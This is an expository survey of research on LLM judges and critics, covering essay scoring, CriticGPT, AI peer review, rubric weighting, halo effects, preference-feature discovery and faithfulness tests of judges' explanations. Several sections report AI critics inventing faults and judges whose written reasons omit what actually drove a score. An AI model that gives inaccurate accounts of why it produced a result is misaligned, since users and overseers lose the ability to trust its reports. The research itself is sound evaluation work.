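When a judge gives its score before its explanation, the reasons it writes cannot have influenced the score. The score can influence the reasons, however, because a judge that has already written "3" has to justify a middling mark, and most essays contain enough faults to make that easy.

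If the judge writes its critique before the score, the model uses the critique when producing the score. A judge that overlooks the one school the essay cites, and writes that the essay has no evidence, will probably give a lower score as a result. The critique can affect the score in this order, but the order does not show that it did. A model with a reasoning step also writes working notes before both the critique and the score, so the order of the visible output may reveal little.

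Developers can also split the work into stages. In the autumn of 2025, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added one AI review, without a score, to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, with each stage receiving the results of the earlier ones. The model could run code to check the mathematics and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it.

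The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers, who rated their agreement with statements about each review from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. But they also scored higher for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38) and for containing technical errors of their own (by 0.22). The survey was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical.

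### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A model may recognise that an answer is poor without being able to say what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this gap. They trained language models at OpenAI to summarise an aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write a criticism of it.

To compare a model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to state them, the researchers had it produce two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first method picked the answer that the model considered less likely to be flawed. The second had the model criticise both answers. A human then judged how serious each criticism was, disregarding invalid ones, and the answer with the less serious criticism was picked. If the model could state every flaw it detected, the second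 method should choose as well as the first.

On summaries, the model's judgement alone led to better choices than its critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The same was true of 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. On addition and a reading-comprehension test, the critiques led to better choices. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques.

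Saunders and colleagues also suggest another possible explanation for the gap on summaries. A model could recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often have flaws, and so correctly judge a summary to be flawed without having found a flaw to report.

These models had to produce a criticism when asked for one, even if the answer was perfect. The researchers therefore used one score to decide whether an answer needed criticism and another to decide whether the criticism was good. A judge that is only told to list weaknesses has neither safeguard.

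### Invented faults

Two years later, another OpenAI team (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) documented what happens when a critic readily reports faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they trained a model, CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so they knew of at least one real fault when they ranked critiques of that code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

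CriticGPT quotes a passage of code and attaches a comment to it. Each comment therefore refers to a specific place in the code, but the quoted passage may have nothing wrong with it. CriticGPT caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. It also reported bugs that did not exist and raised trivial points much more often than they did.

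Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a spurious one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of quoted passages

A larger k favours longer critiques, which include more real bugs but also more invented ones. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than contractors working without it.

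Newer systems seem less prone to this, at least for clear-cut errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. The errors included flipped signs, inconsistent percentages and citations that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. On the unaltered papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. However, the researchers counted only definite claims, and used language models and automatic checks rather than experts to decide which were false.

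Error detection depended heavily on the model. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions, GPT-5.5's rate barely changed (61.3%), while Gemini's rose to 37.3%.

Misrepresented citations were especially hard to catch in astrophysics papers, because the evidence is in another paper. A system built by the same researchers, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of these errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning papers, several systems that weren't required to retrieve the cited papers did at least as well, apparently because their models had already learned the literature.

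Counts of invented faults can be too high, because a criticism missing from the answer key may still be right. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), researchers examined 100 of their system's criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing on a list of known limitations. They judged 67 valid or plausibly valid, and another 20 repeated limitations that the criticized papers had already acknowledged. The rest included complaints about missing comparisons that were in the supplementary tables. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a similar check of 25 apparent false alarms by LLM judges. In 22 cases, the judge had found a real error other than the one being tested.

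### Norms in critiques of research papers

A flipped sign is an undisputed fault, so finding one tests whether a reviewer can read and calculate. But many criticisms of research depend on norms that vary by field. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied such criticisms in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models that have since been superseded, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

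The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether it came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79.1% for the worst. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. Unlike the human reviewers, the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them avoid minor points.

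In written comments, the scientists noted 260 weaknesses of the AI reviews. The most common type, with 54 comments, was a criticism that ignored the norms of the field. For example, a GPT-5.2 review criticised a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the collaboration at CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. The criticism was accurate about the paper and based on a recognised norm, reproducibility, but this field applies it differently.

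Such cases are less clear than the significance test in the uniforms essay. The expert showed that physicists at CERN do not follow the norm, but did not show that they shouldn't. An outsider might reasonably want the details published. But GPT-5.2 faulted this paper for the omission, although its authors had done what their field expects. To ground the critique, GPT-5.2 would have had to argue against the practice itself.

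Another 37 comments were about claims that a paper lacked something it actually contained. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the study included an equation and several lines of text on that correction. The norm was appropriate here, and the criticism failed because the model had missed or lost track of a passage. Better reading would fix this criticism but not the one about particle physics.

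Kim, Yoon and colleagues also built an automated test in which a language model replaces the experts. Its results suggest that the trade-off seen with CriticGPT can be avoided. When the researchers raised the limit from five criticisms per paper to fifteen, GPT-5.4's average rose from 3.6 to 7.4. Its criticisms covered 42% of the human reviewers' best points, up from 27%, and the share that were correct, significant and well supported stayed at about 95%.

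A prompt can make critiques look better grounded without helping the model choose better what to criticise. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human reviews from a large AI conference with reviews by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model. They labelled each criticism using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments, which includes data (the facts cited), a warrant (the reasoning that connects them to the claim) and backing (support for that reasoning). These resemble the three links, but backing supports a warrant in general and need not show that the warrant applies to the particular case.

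In a sample of 600 papers, human criticisms averaged 1.58 and Gemma's 1.77 on a scale from 1 (a bare claim) to 5 (one that also addresses counterarguments). A prompt that emphasised experts' concerns, such as the importance of the problem, raised Gemma's average to 2.96. But the share of its criticisms that addressed a paper's concepts, contribution or significance rose only from 38% to 41%, below the human reviewers' 45%. The exact figures may be off because Gemma also did the labelling, and its labels agreed only moderately with human ones.

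### Comments on 3,041 computer science answers

A student may need to know what they have misunderstood as well as what they have left out. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) tested whether LLM judges explain both, using 3,041 answers by 79 students to 50 questions at a Spanish university. Instructors had given each answer a mark out of 10 and a comment. Three inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, then did the same using the question, the student's answer and an ideal answer, but no examples of marked work.

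The models' total scores correlated with the instructors' marks at 0.785 to 0.815, but the models differed in strictness. On average, Qwen was 1.28 points more generous than the instructors, and DeepSeek was 0.55 points stricter. All three models were most accurate on software testing and less accurate on topics that require reasoning about design.

Each model also gave separate scores for coverage and accuracy, for justification and reasoning, and for terminology and clarity. These scores correlated with one another at between 0.82 and 0.99, so a student who gets 7 for coverage, 7 for reasoning and 6 for terminology learns little more about what was wrong with the answer than they would from a single 7.

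The overlap also produced a misleading weight. When Zhao and colleagues used DeepSeek's three sub-scores to predict the instructors' marks, terminology got a weight of −0.12, even though by itself it correlated positively with the marks (0.65). Correlated features can reverse the sign of a weight, as they did in e-rater's models, so the negative weight does not mean that the instructors or DeepSeek penalized precise terminology. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemini.

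The comments differed most on the weakest answers, those to which the instructors gave 0 to 2 points:

| Share of comments that | Instructors | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Include praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |

Across all answers, the instructors flagged misconceptions in 15.0% of their comments and the models in 4.8% to 7.4%. The instructors flagged them much more often in weak answers, while the models hardly did. Zhao and colleagues describe the models' comments as a checklist of what an answer covers. That is understandable given the prompt. A model can find an omission by comparing the answer with the ideal one, but to report a misconception it has to identify what the student believes and explain why it is wrong. The instructors, however, rarely told the weakest students how to improve.

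Some of the gap may arise because Zhao and colleagues detected misconceptions by searching the comments for wording such as "confus" and "incorrect". This search could miss a comment like "the test comes before the code, not after it", which corrects a misconception, and it would miss more comments from models that phrase criticism gently. The instructors also had more room to discuss errors, since they wrote 59 words on average compared with 23 to 28 for the models, though length alone probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference.

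It is harder to know how far the result extends to other models and prompts. The study covers one course and three cheap models from 2025, and Zhao and colleagues suggest testing whether an explicit instruction to look for misconceptions would help. The results are a good reason not to rely on a cheap model with a generic prompt for diagnosis, but they are weak evidence about what the best current models would find if a teacher asked them to look for misunderstandings.

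### Whether LLM judges show more halo than people

The overlapping sub-scores could reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of the work influences the marks for each criterion. They could also be accurate, since students who cover a topic well often reason well about it. The computer science data are not enough to tell which, because the instructors gave only overall marks.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) directly compared LLM judges with human raters. The audit covered twelve LLM judges and 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli preregistered it, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. To measure halo, Sunkavalli first removed the part of each mark that the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty would predict, then calculated how strongly the remainders correlated across criteria.

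The planned comparison seemed to show more halo in the LLM judges, with an average of 0.26 compared with 0.15 for trained human raters. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays on one set of criteria, and the people had marked English essays on others. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges mark the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| English essays | Median LLM judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
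|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence of excess halo in LLM judges but regards the question as unresolved. The second comparison was not originally planned, and the measure is sensitive to how the analysis is set up. The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 in the earlier analysis.

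Halo makes sub-scores less useful for diagnosis, even if LLM judges are no more prone to it than people. Asking for each criterion in a separate call reduced halo in five of six cheaper judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Part of the reason may be that in a single call, a judge writes each sub-score with the earlier ones in its context.

The judges differed much more clearly in severity. On the Portuguese essays, the average marks of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000, although all twelve judges' marks correlated about equally with human marks. Two such judges could rank the evidence in two essays the same way but differ on whether either essay has enough.

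### Sound inference treated as a fault

A judge can also apply an appropriate norm too literally. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. They told the models to convey in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express, without repeating or summarising the exact wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, judged the interpretations. One of its criteria was "faithfulness", which here means that an interpretation stays within what the source supports, not that an explanation reports what produced a score.

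In one excerpt, an interviewer exclaims "oh my god, that's a lot", which a model interpreted as astonishment. Three human raters gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". That description is accurate, and a rule against unsupported additions is sensible for summaries. But this task required the model to go beyond the wording, and the tone of the exclamation supports the inference.

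The judge also made the opposite mistake. In another excerpt, the speaker says little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model interpreted as describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this interpretation the maximum score and called it faithful to the speaker's statement, while the human raters gave it an average of 2.22. The interpretation shares the excerpt's topic but has almost no support in it, so the judge misapplied its own standard of faithfulness.

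Han and colleagues chose these examples because they were among the largest disagreements in a sample of 60 interpretations, so they do not show how often the problem occurs. The human scores also combined accuracy, nuance and coherence, so they could be expected to differ somewhat from a score for faithfulness alone. The judge's written reasons were still useful, because the researchers could not have learned from a score of 2 why the judge disagreed with the human raters. From the phrase "not explicitly stated", they could see which norm the judge had cited and that it did not suit the task.

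## Written criteria combined with numerical weights

An LLM judge can score an essay on several criteria and then give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from those scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures this by fitting formulas to predict a judge's verdicts from its criterion scores, including formulas in which criteria interact. The share of variation in verdicts that these formulas explained ranged from 74% for GPT-4o-mini to 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so a reader would learn very little about DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts from its criterion scores.

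Developers can avoid this by using a separate rule, instead of the model, to compute the overall score. A program marks each written criterion, and the rule turns the marks into a score. *EssayCBM* (2025) describes one such essay grader, which predicts marks for eight criteria, such as evidence use, organisation and grammar, and computes the grade from those marks alone.

### The uniforms essay with three criteria

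Suppose a language model marks the uniforms essay from 0 to 2 on three criteria. For evidence, an essay gets 0 if nothing in it counts against other explanations of the results, 1 if something counts against one of them, and 2 if it deals with two or more. The formula is

score = 1 + 0.75 × claim + 1.25 × evidence + 0.5 × language

| Criterion | Mark | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: the essay states a clear claim and keeps to it | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
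| Evidence: the evidence counts against other explanations | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Language: errors do not distract the reader | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the starting value of 1, the essay again gets 3.0. The table now shows the student a fault in the essay as well as how the program calculated the score, and the wording of the criterion gives part of the norm behind that fault.

This changes what the student has to do to raise the score. Adding ten phrases like "according to many people" does not raise it, and neither does citing three more schools whose results rose after they introduced uniforms. Citing a neighbouring school without uniforms whose results stayed flat raises the evidence mark to 1 and the score to 4.25. This assumes that the model applies the criterion correctly.

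The weighted criteria still lack conditions and exceptions. The essay about the boy sent home for wearing trainers doesn't need evidence against other explanations, but without it the essay gets 0 for evidence and at most 3.5 overall. The developers could fix this by adding "where another explanation is plausible" to the criterion. Changing the weight wouldn't fix it, because a lower weight would also reduce the penalty for the uniforms essay, which does need that evidence. The formula settles conflicts between criteria by trading them off at a fixed rate, but it includes no justification for that rate.

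The table also doesn't include the reason other explanations matter. The developers could print that reason beside the criterion, but the program would calculate the same score even if the reason were wrong.

### How AnalyticScore marks an answer

Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore to follow their four principles. It scores one- to five-sentence answers to science and reading questions. One question is about how pandas and koalas are similar, and how both differ from pythons.

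1. **Finding the components.** GPT-4.1 reads students' answers without their scores and extracts 15 "analytic components", which are statements that students make. (One two-part question has 30.) For the panda question, a component might be "pandas and koalas each depend on one plant for food". Test developers can review and edit the list.
2. **Marking each component.** A smaller language model compares a new answer with each component. It gives a 2 if the answer contains a direct paraphrase, a 1 for a partial paraphrase and a 0 for none. The model writes out its reasoning first, but the program discards this text. It runs the model several times and keeps the first mark to come up three times.
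3. **Calculating the score.** Each component has a separate weight for each of its three possible marks, so a partial paraphrase need not be worth half of a full one. The program adds up the weights that apply and compares the total with a series of thresholds.

The program uses human scores only in the last step, to learn the weights and thresholds. Suppose the thresholds for 1, 2 and 3 points are −0.5, 0.8 and 2.0, and an answer's weights add up to 1.4. The answer gets 2 points. If a teacher decides that a component marked "partial" is fully present, and its weight therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the total becomes 2.1 and the answer gets 3 points. AnalyticScore can include this kind of "if instead" statement in its explanation.

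The explanation faithfully shows how the marks produce the total. It doesn't show how the language model arrived at each mark, just as the linear scorer's table didn't show how the program counted phrases. But a teacher can check a mark by reading the answer, which is much easier than checking a total.

A student therefore learns the score, what produced it, and which statements the answer contains or lacks. A missing statement may not be a fault, because its weight shows only that answers containing it tended to get higher scores from human raters. The statements come from students' own answers, so some could even be common mistakes.

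The sum may also misrepresent the norm. If the raters wanted at least one similarity and one difference, a student could make up for a missing difference by listing more similarities. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding weights may be too simple for questions with complex scoring logic.

### Accuracy and agreement with human markers

Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on the same ten exam questions as the fine-tuned text models. The table gives the average agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

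| Scorer | All questions | Science | Reading: informational | Reading: literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters with each other | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Best opaque scorer in each column | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AnalyticScore with GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Using readable components lowers performance by 0.06 on average, and by more on reading than on science. That loss may be acceptable for an exam where students can appeal, though all the programs are well behind human raters on literature. The marking step doesn't need an expensive model. A small Llama model averaged 0.58 at first, but reached 0.71 after training on marks from a stronger model.

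The researchers also tested whether people would mark the components the same way. Seven people, most of them experienced instructors, marked 50 answer-component pairs in each of the three subject areas. The seven included two of the researchers, but none had seen the models' marks. Their agreement with each other was acceptable but not high, at about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The trained Llama model agreed with their majority verdict at 0.90 in science, 0.72 on informational texts and 0.81 on literature.

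Agreement was mostly on components that were clearly present or absent, and was much weaker on partial paraphrases. In science, the human markers gave a "partial" mark to an estimated 4% of pairs and GPT-4.1-mini gave it to 13%, and they often chose different pairs. A teacher may therefore agree with a student who disputes a "partial", although the exact rates are uncertain with 50 pairs in each area.

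Human markers could agree with every mark even if the components were the wrong things to look for. Kim and colleagues could not test whether the components match the knowledge each question was meant to assess, because they had no access to the test designers' decisions. They warn that an interpretable scorer can create "a false sense of validity" if nobody audits it.

### Criteria fitted to experts and to individual judges

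In an earlier design, a language model writes the criteria itself. *HD-EVAL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 divide a task, such as judging a conversation, into up to four criteria. GPT-4 divided the most important of these again, to a maximum of three levels, and scored each item on every criterion. The researchers then fitted a formula or a small neural network to experts' scores.

On conversations, the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 for GPT-4 alone to 0.62 with the neural network. An ordinary weighted sum reached 0.60, so using a readable rule lowered the correlation only slightly. But fitting the weights mattered. On one set of sentences generated from data, weighting all the criteria equally gave a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4 alone and 0.51 for the neural network.

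HD-Eval measures a criterion's importance by shuffling its scores among the items and checking how much worse the predictions become. This can miss a criterion that experts apply. If every essay in a batch keeps to its claim, shuffling the relevance scores changes nothing, so HD-Eval would treat relevance as unimportant, even though the experts might penalise an essay that strayed. Liu and colleagues also note that no human expert helped to write the criteria, and that some tasks may not divide neatly into parts.

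HD-Eval fits one rule to all the experts, but people who use the same criteria may combine them differently. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) fits a rule to each person. Eight of its nine questions about conversations with an IT help assistant covered matters such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth was about how satisfied the user would be overall. GPT-3.5 took each question separately and gave a probability for each possible answer. A small neural network then used all these probabilities to predict how a particular person would answer. Some of the network's weights were shared by all 24 people in the study, and others were specific to one person.

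The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of artificial conversations and tested it on 223 ratings of real ones. GPT-3.5's own estimates of satisfaction correlated with people's ratings at 0.14, with a typical error of 0.90 points on a four-point scale. The network's predictions correlated at 0.35, with an error of 0.42. The network's two figures are hard to reconcile, because guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.82, and if the ratings vary by about that much, a correlation of 0.35 should leave an error of at least 0.77. The network clearly helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

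Removing the person-specific weights raised the error to 0.60 and lowered the correlation to 0.20. Hashemi and colleagues point out that people may like different things, combine their preferences differently, or use the numbers on the scale differently. The network adjusts for all three without distinguishing them. If it predicted a 3 for the uniforms essay from one teacher and a 4 from another, the student couldn't tell whether the teachers disagreed about evidence or one was more generous. The network also has no single weight for each criterion, so it is harder to read what produced the score than it is with AnalyticScore.

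### Whether a label matches what the program measures

LLM-Rubric also shows how a label can mislead. GPT-3.5's answers about redundancy had almost no correlation with people's answers (0.03). The network's predictions for redundancy correlated much better (0.28), because it also used GPT-3.5's answers to the other eight questions. The score labelled "redundancy" is therefore more accurate, but much of the information in it is about other qualities.

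In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for a similar problem inside language models. They used 25 fairly small open models to score English writing by college students in Taiwan. For each criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary, they compared a model's internal activity on good responses with its activity on versions made worse only in that respect. The difference gave them a "direction" for that criterion. In the longer writing tasks, these directions were partly distinct, so the models represented something about each criterion.

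The researchers then pushed a model's internal activity along one of these directions while it scored a response with damaged grammar. Pushing along the grammar direction changed the score only about 2% more than pushing along an unrelated one, such as vocabulary. The scores seem to depend mostly on a general sense of quality, whatever the criterion. However, each direction came from at most 12 pairs of responses, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the best current judges may do better.

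*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two LLM judges separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did. But the judges' scores grouped the criteria differently, so the judges may have understood some of the labels differently from the experts.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave four AI judges identical criteria for essays by learners of English. The judges' average agreement with each other was 0.38 (weighted kappa), but their agreement with human marks was only 0.18. The judges also agreed more with each other than with the human marks on all seven sets of material with graded criteria. The human marks may be noisy, or the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Either way, agreement between two LLM judges on "use of evidence"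 is weak support for the claim that they measure what teachers mean by it.

The numbers attached to a rubric's levels can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering but kept the descriptions, and the change affected every judge it tested to some degree.

These problems weaken the case for combining written criteria with weights, but people can still dispute a specific part of the result, which is the method's main advantage. A teacher who thinks the uniforms essay deserves a 1 for evidence can change that mark and see the score rise to 4.25. Another teacher may accept the mark but object to the weight. Developers can also compare the program's evidence marks with teachers' marks to find out whether that criterion is the source of the errors. Huang and colleagues describe a related safeguard in the Duolingo English Test. The test restricts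 each feature that a language model scores to one part of the assessment, so an error there can't spread to the others, although the label on that part could still be wrong.

### Finding criteria in existing judgments

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with people's choices and looking for readable criteria that predict them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this for seven datasets of people's choices between AI answers. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct each item from a few active features out of a larger set.

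The researchers converted both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtracted one from the other. For each dataset, the autoencoder learned 32 features of these differences, of which about four were active in a typical pair. A language model examined five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then tried to identify the described feature in 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the descriptions that failed this check. For each remaining feature, they fitted a logistic regression to people's choices:

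P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length))

A positive β means that people tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, after allowing for length. The researchers also converted each β into the average change in an answer's chance of winning:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
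| HH-RLHF, choices for training a helpful and harmless assistant | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM, conversations about contested topics | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some preferences reversed from one community to another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often train one model on a mix of such datasets. A regression on the mix could give jokes a weight near zero, even though each community cares about them.

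The features captured 67% of an opaque reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, people had also explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for random inactive features. The method therefore recovers some of the reasons people give, but Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not have caused the choices.

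The result for sustainability shows why a discovered criterion isn't yet a norm. When the researchers read the examples from the Community Alignment study, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so the norm was probably closer to "answer what the user asked". Someone who read only the label and the number might instead conclude that participants disliked environmentalism, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability could mark down a good answer to someone who had asked about it.

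*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 27,734 pairs of answers. All three judges tended to prefer answers focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty. Of the 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed the check.

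Readable features missed much of what drove the judges' choices. They predicted those choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained on the judges' own choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 had a reliable description.

Researchers can also put the criteria into words before measuring them. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had people and language models compare pairs of AI answers to programming requests and list the differences. A language model then marked which answer in each pair did better on each item, and the researchers fitted separate regressions to the choices of software developers and of each of 13 AI judges. In chats about code, the judges favoured longer explanations and the developers favoured shorter ones. Mittal and colleagues treat their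 items as aids to diagnosis "rather than definitive criteria for code quality".

### Whether a discovered preference is justified

On LMArena, many of the refusals that users voted against were correct refusals of toxic requests, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. The regression identified which choices to examine, but to judge them mistaken the researchers needed a norm from outside the data, that a model should refuse toxic requests even if users prefer an answer.

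Legal advice is less clear-cut. Wedgwood and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's choices with those of Reddit users and found that the model more strongly favoured answers that clarified facts or formal procedures over those that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment. The difference was about 16 percentage points. GPT-5.1's caution could protect people from expensive mistakes, or it could discourage someone with a strong case from suing. Deciding which is true requires knowing the law and the person's situation, and neither set of choices contains that information. Wedgwood and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which preferences make a model a suitable judge for a particular task.

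## Whether a written explanation reports what produced the score

A critique can name a real fault in an essay without reporting what determined the score. Readers can't tell from the critique alone whether the fault affected the score, but someone with access to the evaluator can test this by changing the essay, or the information that comes with it, and seeing what happens to the score.

Suppose a version of the uniforms essay contains a paragraph about school lunches. An LLM judge gives the essay a 3 and writes that this paragraph distracts from the argument. In a deletion test, an experimenter removes the paragraph and has the judge score the essay again. If the paragraph lowered the original score, the new score should be higher.

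In a cue test, the experimenter keeps the essay the same and changes something irrelevant, such as a note saying that the author is a professional journalist. If the note raises the score to 4, and the judge's critique praises the "focused argument" without mentioning the note, the critique has left out a cause of the score.

A deletion test shows whether the cited passage affects the score, but not whether it does so for the reason given. The judge may have marked the lunch paragraph down for its spelling. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which LLM judges frequently used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, so a critique may cite the right criterion even though the judge interpreted it differently. Deletion also can't test a criticism like "the evidence is thin", because it refers to missing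 material. And if two paragraphs make the same point, deleting one may not change the score even though the judge relied on that point.

A cue test can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but an explanation that passes may still leave something out, because the judge may respond to cues that nobody tried.

Both tests are harder to run on an evaluator that gives the same essay different scores on different occasions. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives this as one reason existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations of their own outputs. Experimenters can switch off most of the randomness, or score each version many times.

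### A deletion test on lesson transcripts

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues ran a deletion test on transcripts of elementary-school mathematics lessons. An expert had rated each of 6,005 fifteen-minute segments from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. They fine-tuned eight text models on 4,775 of these segments and prompted nine open-weight LLMs to give scores, with one example for each point on the scale. They tested all the models on the remaining 1,230 segments.

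They used SHAP to divide each fine-tuned model's score among the sentences of the segment, and asked each LLM to list the ten sentences that most influenced its score. They then deleted the top ten sentences one by one and had the same model rescore the segment after each deletion. As a control, they deleted random sentences of similar length for six of the models.

The table gives the total change after ten deletions, averaged over segments. A positive number means that the score fell.

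| Scorer | Sentences chosen by | Change, chosen sentences | Change, random sentences | Standard deviation of the scorer's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the LLM itself | 0.17 | −0.08 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Small | the LLM itself | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
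| Qwen3 235B | the LLM itself | 0.39 | −0.04 | 1.13 |

SHAP and the LLMs mostly chose different sentences. The average overlap was 0.085 on a scale from 0 (no shared sentences) to 1 (identical lists), which for two lists of ten means one or two shared sentences. The LLMs picked sentences that look like feedback, such as "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side." SHAP's selections included "1, 2, 3." and "635." A teacher would find the LLMs' choices more plausible, but plausibility doesn't show which sentences the scorers used.

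Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanations are substantially more faithful than those of LLMs and transfer better from one model to another.

### How far the results support that conclusion

The fine-tuned scorers had learned very little about feedback. The best of them, DeBERTa V3 large, missed the expert's rating by 0.96 points on average, the same as always guessing the median rating. On squared error it was slightly better than a constant guess (1.31 against 1.35). Its scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.16 compared with 1.14 for the experts' ratings. SHAP may explain such a scorer faithfully, but a teacher would learn almost nothing about the quality of the lesson from the explanation.

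The changes are also small. No model's score moved by more than 0.04 points per deleted sentence on the seven-point scale. The largest change came from an LLM, Qwen3 235B, after sentences it had chosen itself were deleted. Averaged across models, deleting ten sentences changed the fine-tuned scorers' scores by 0.18 points and the LLMs' scores by 0.17.

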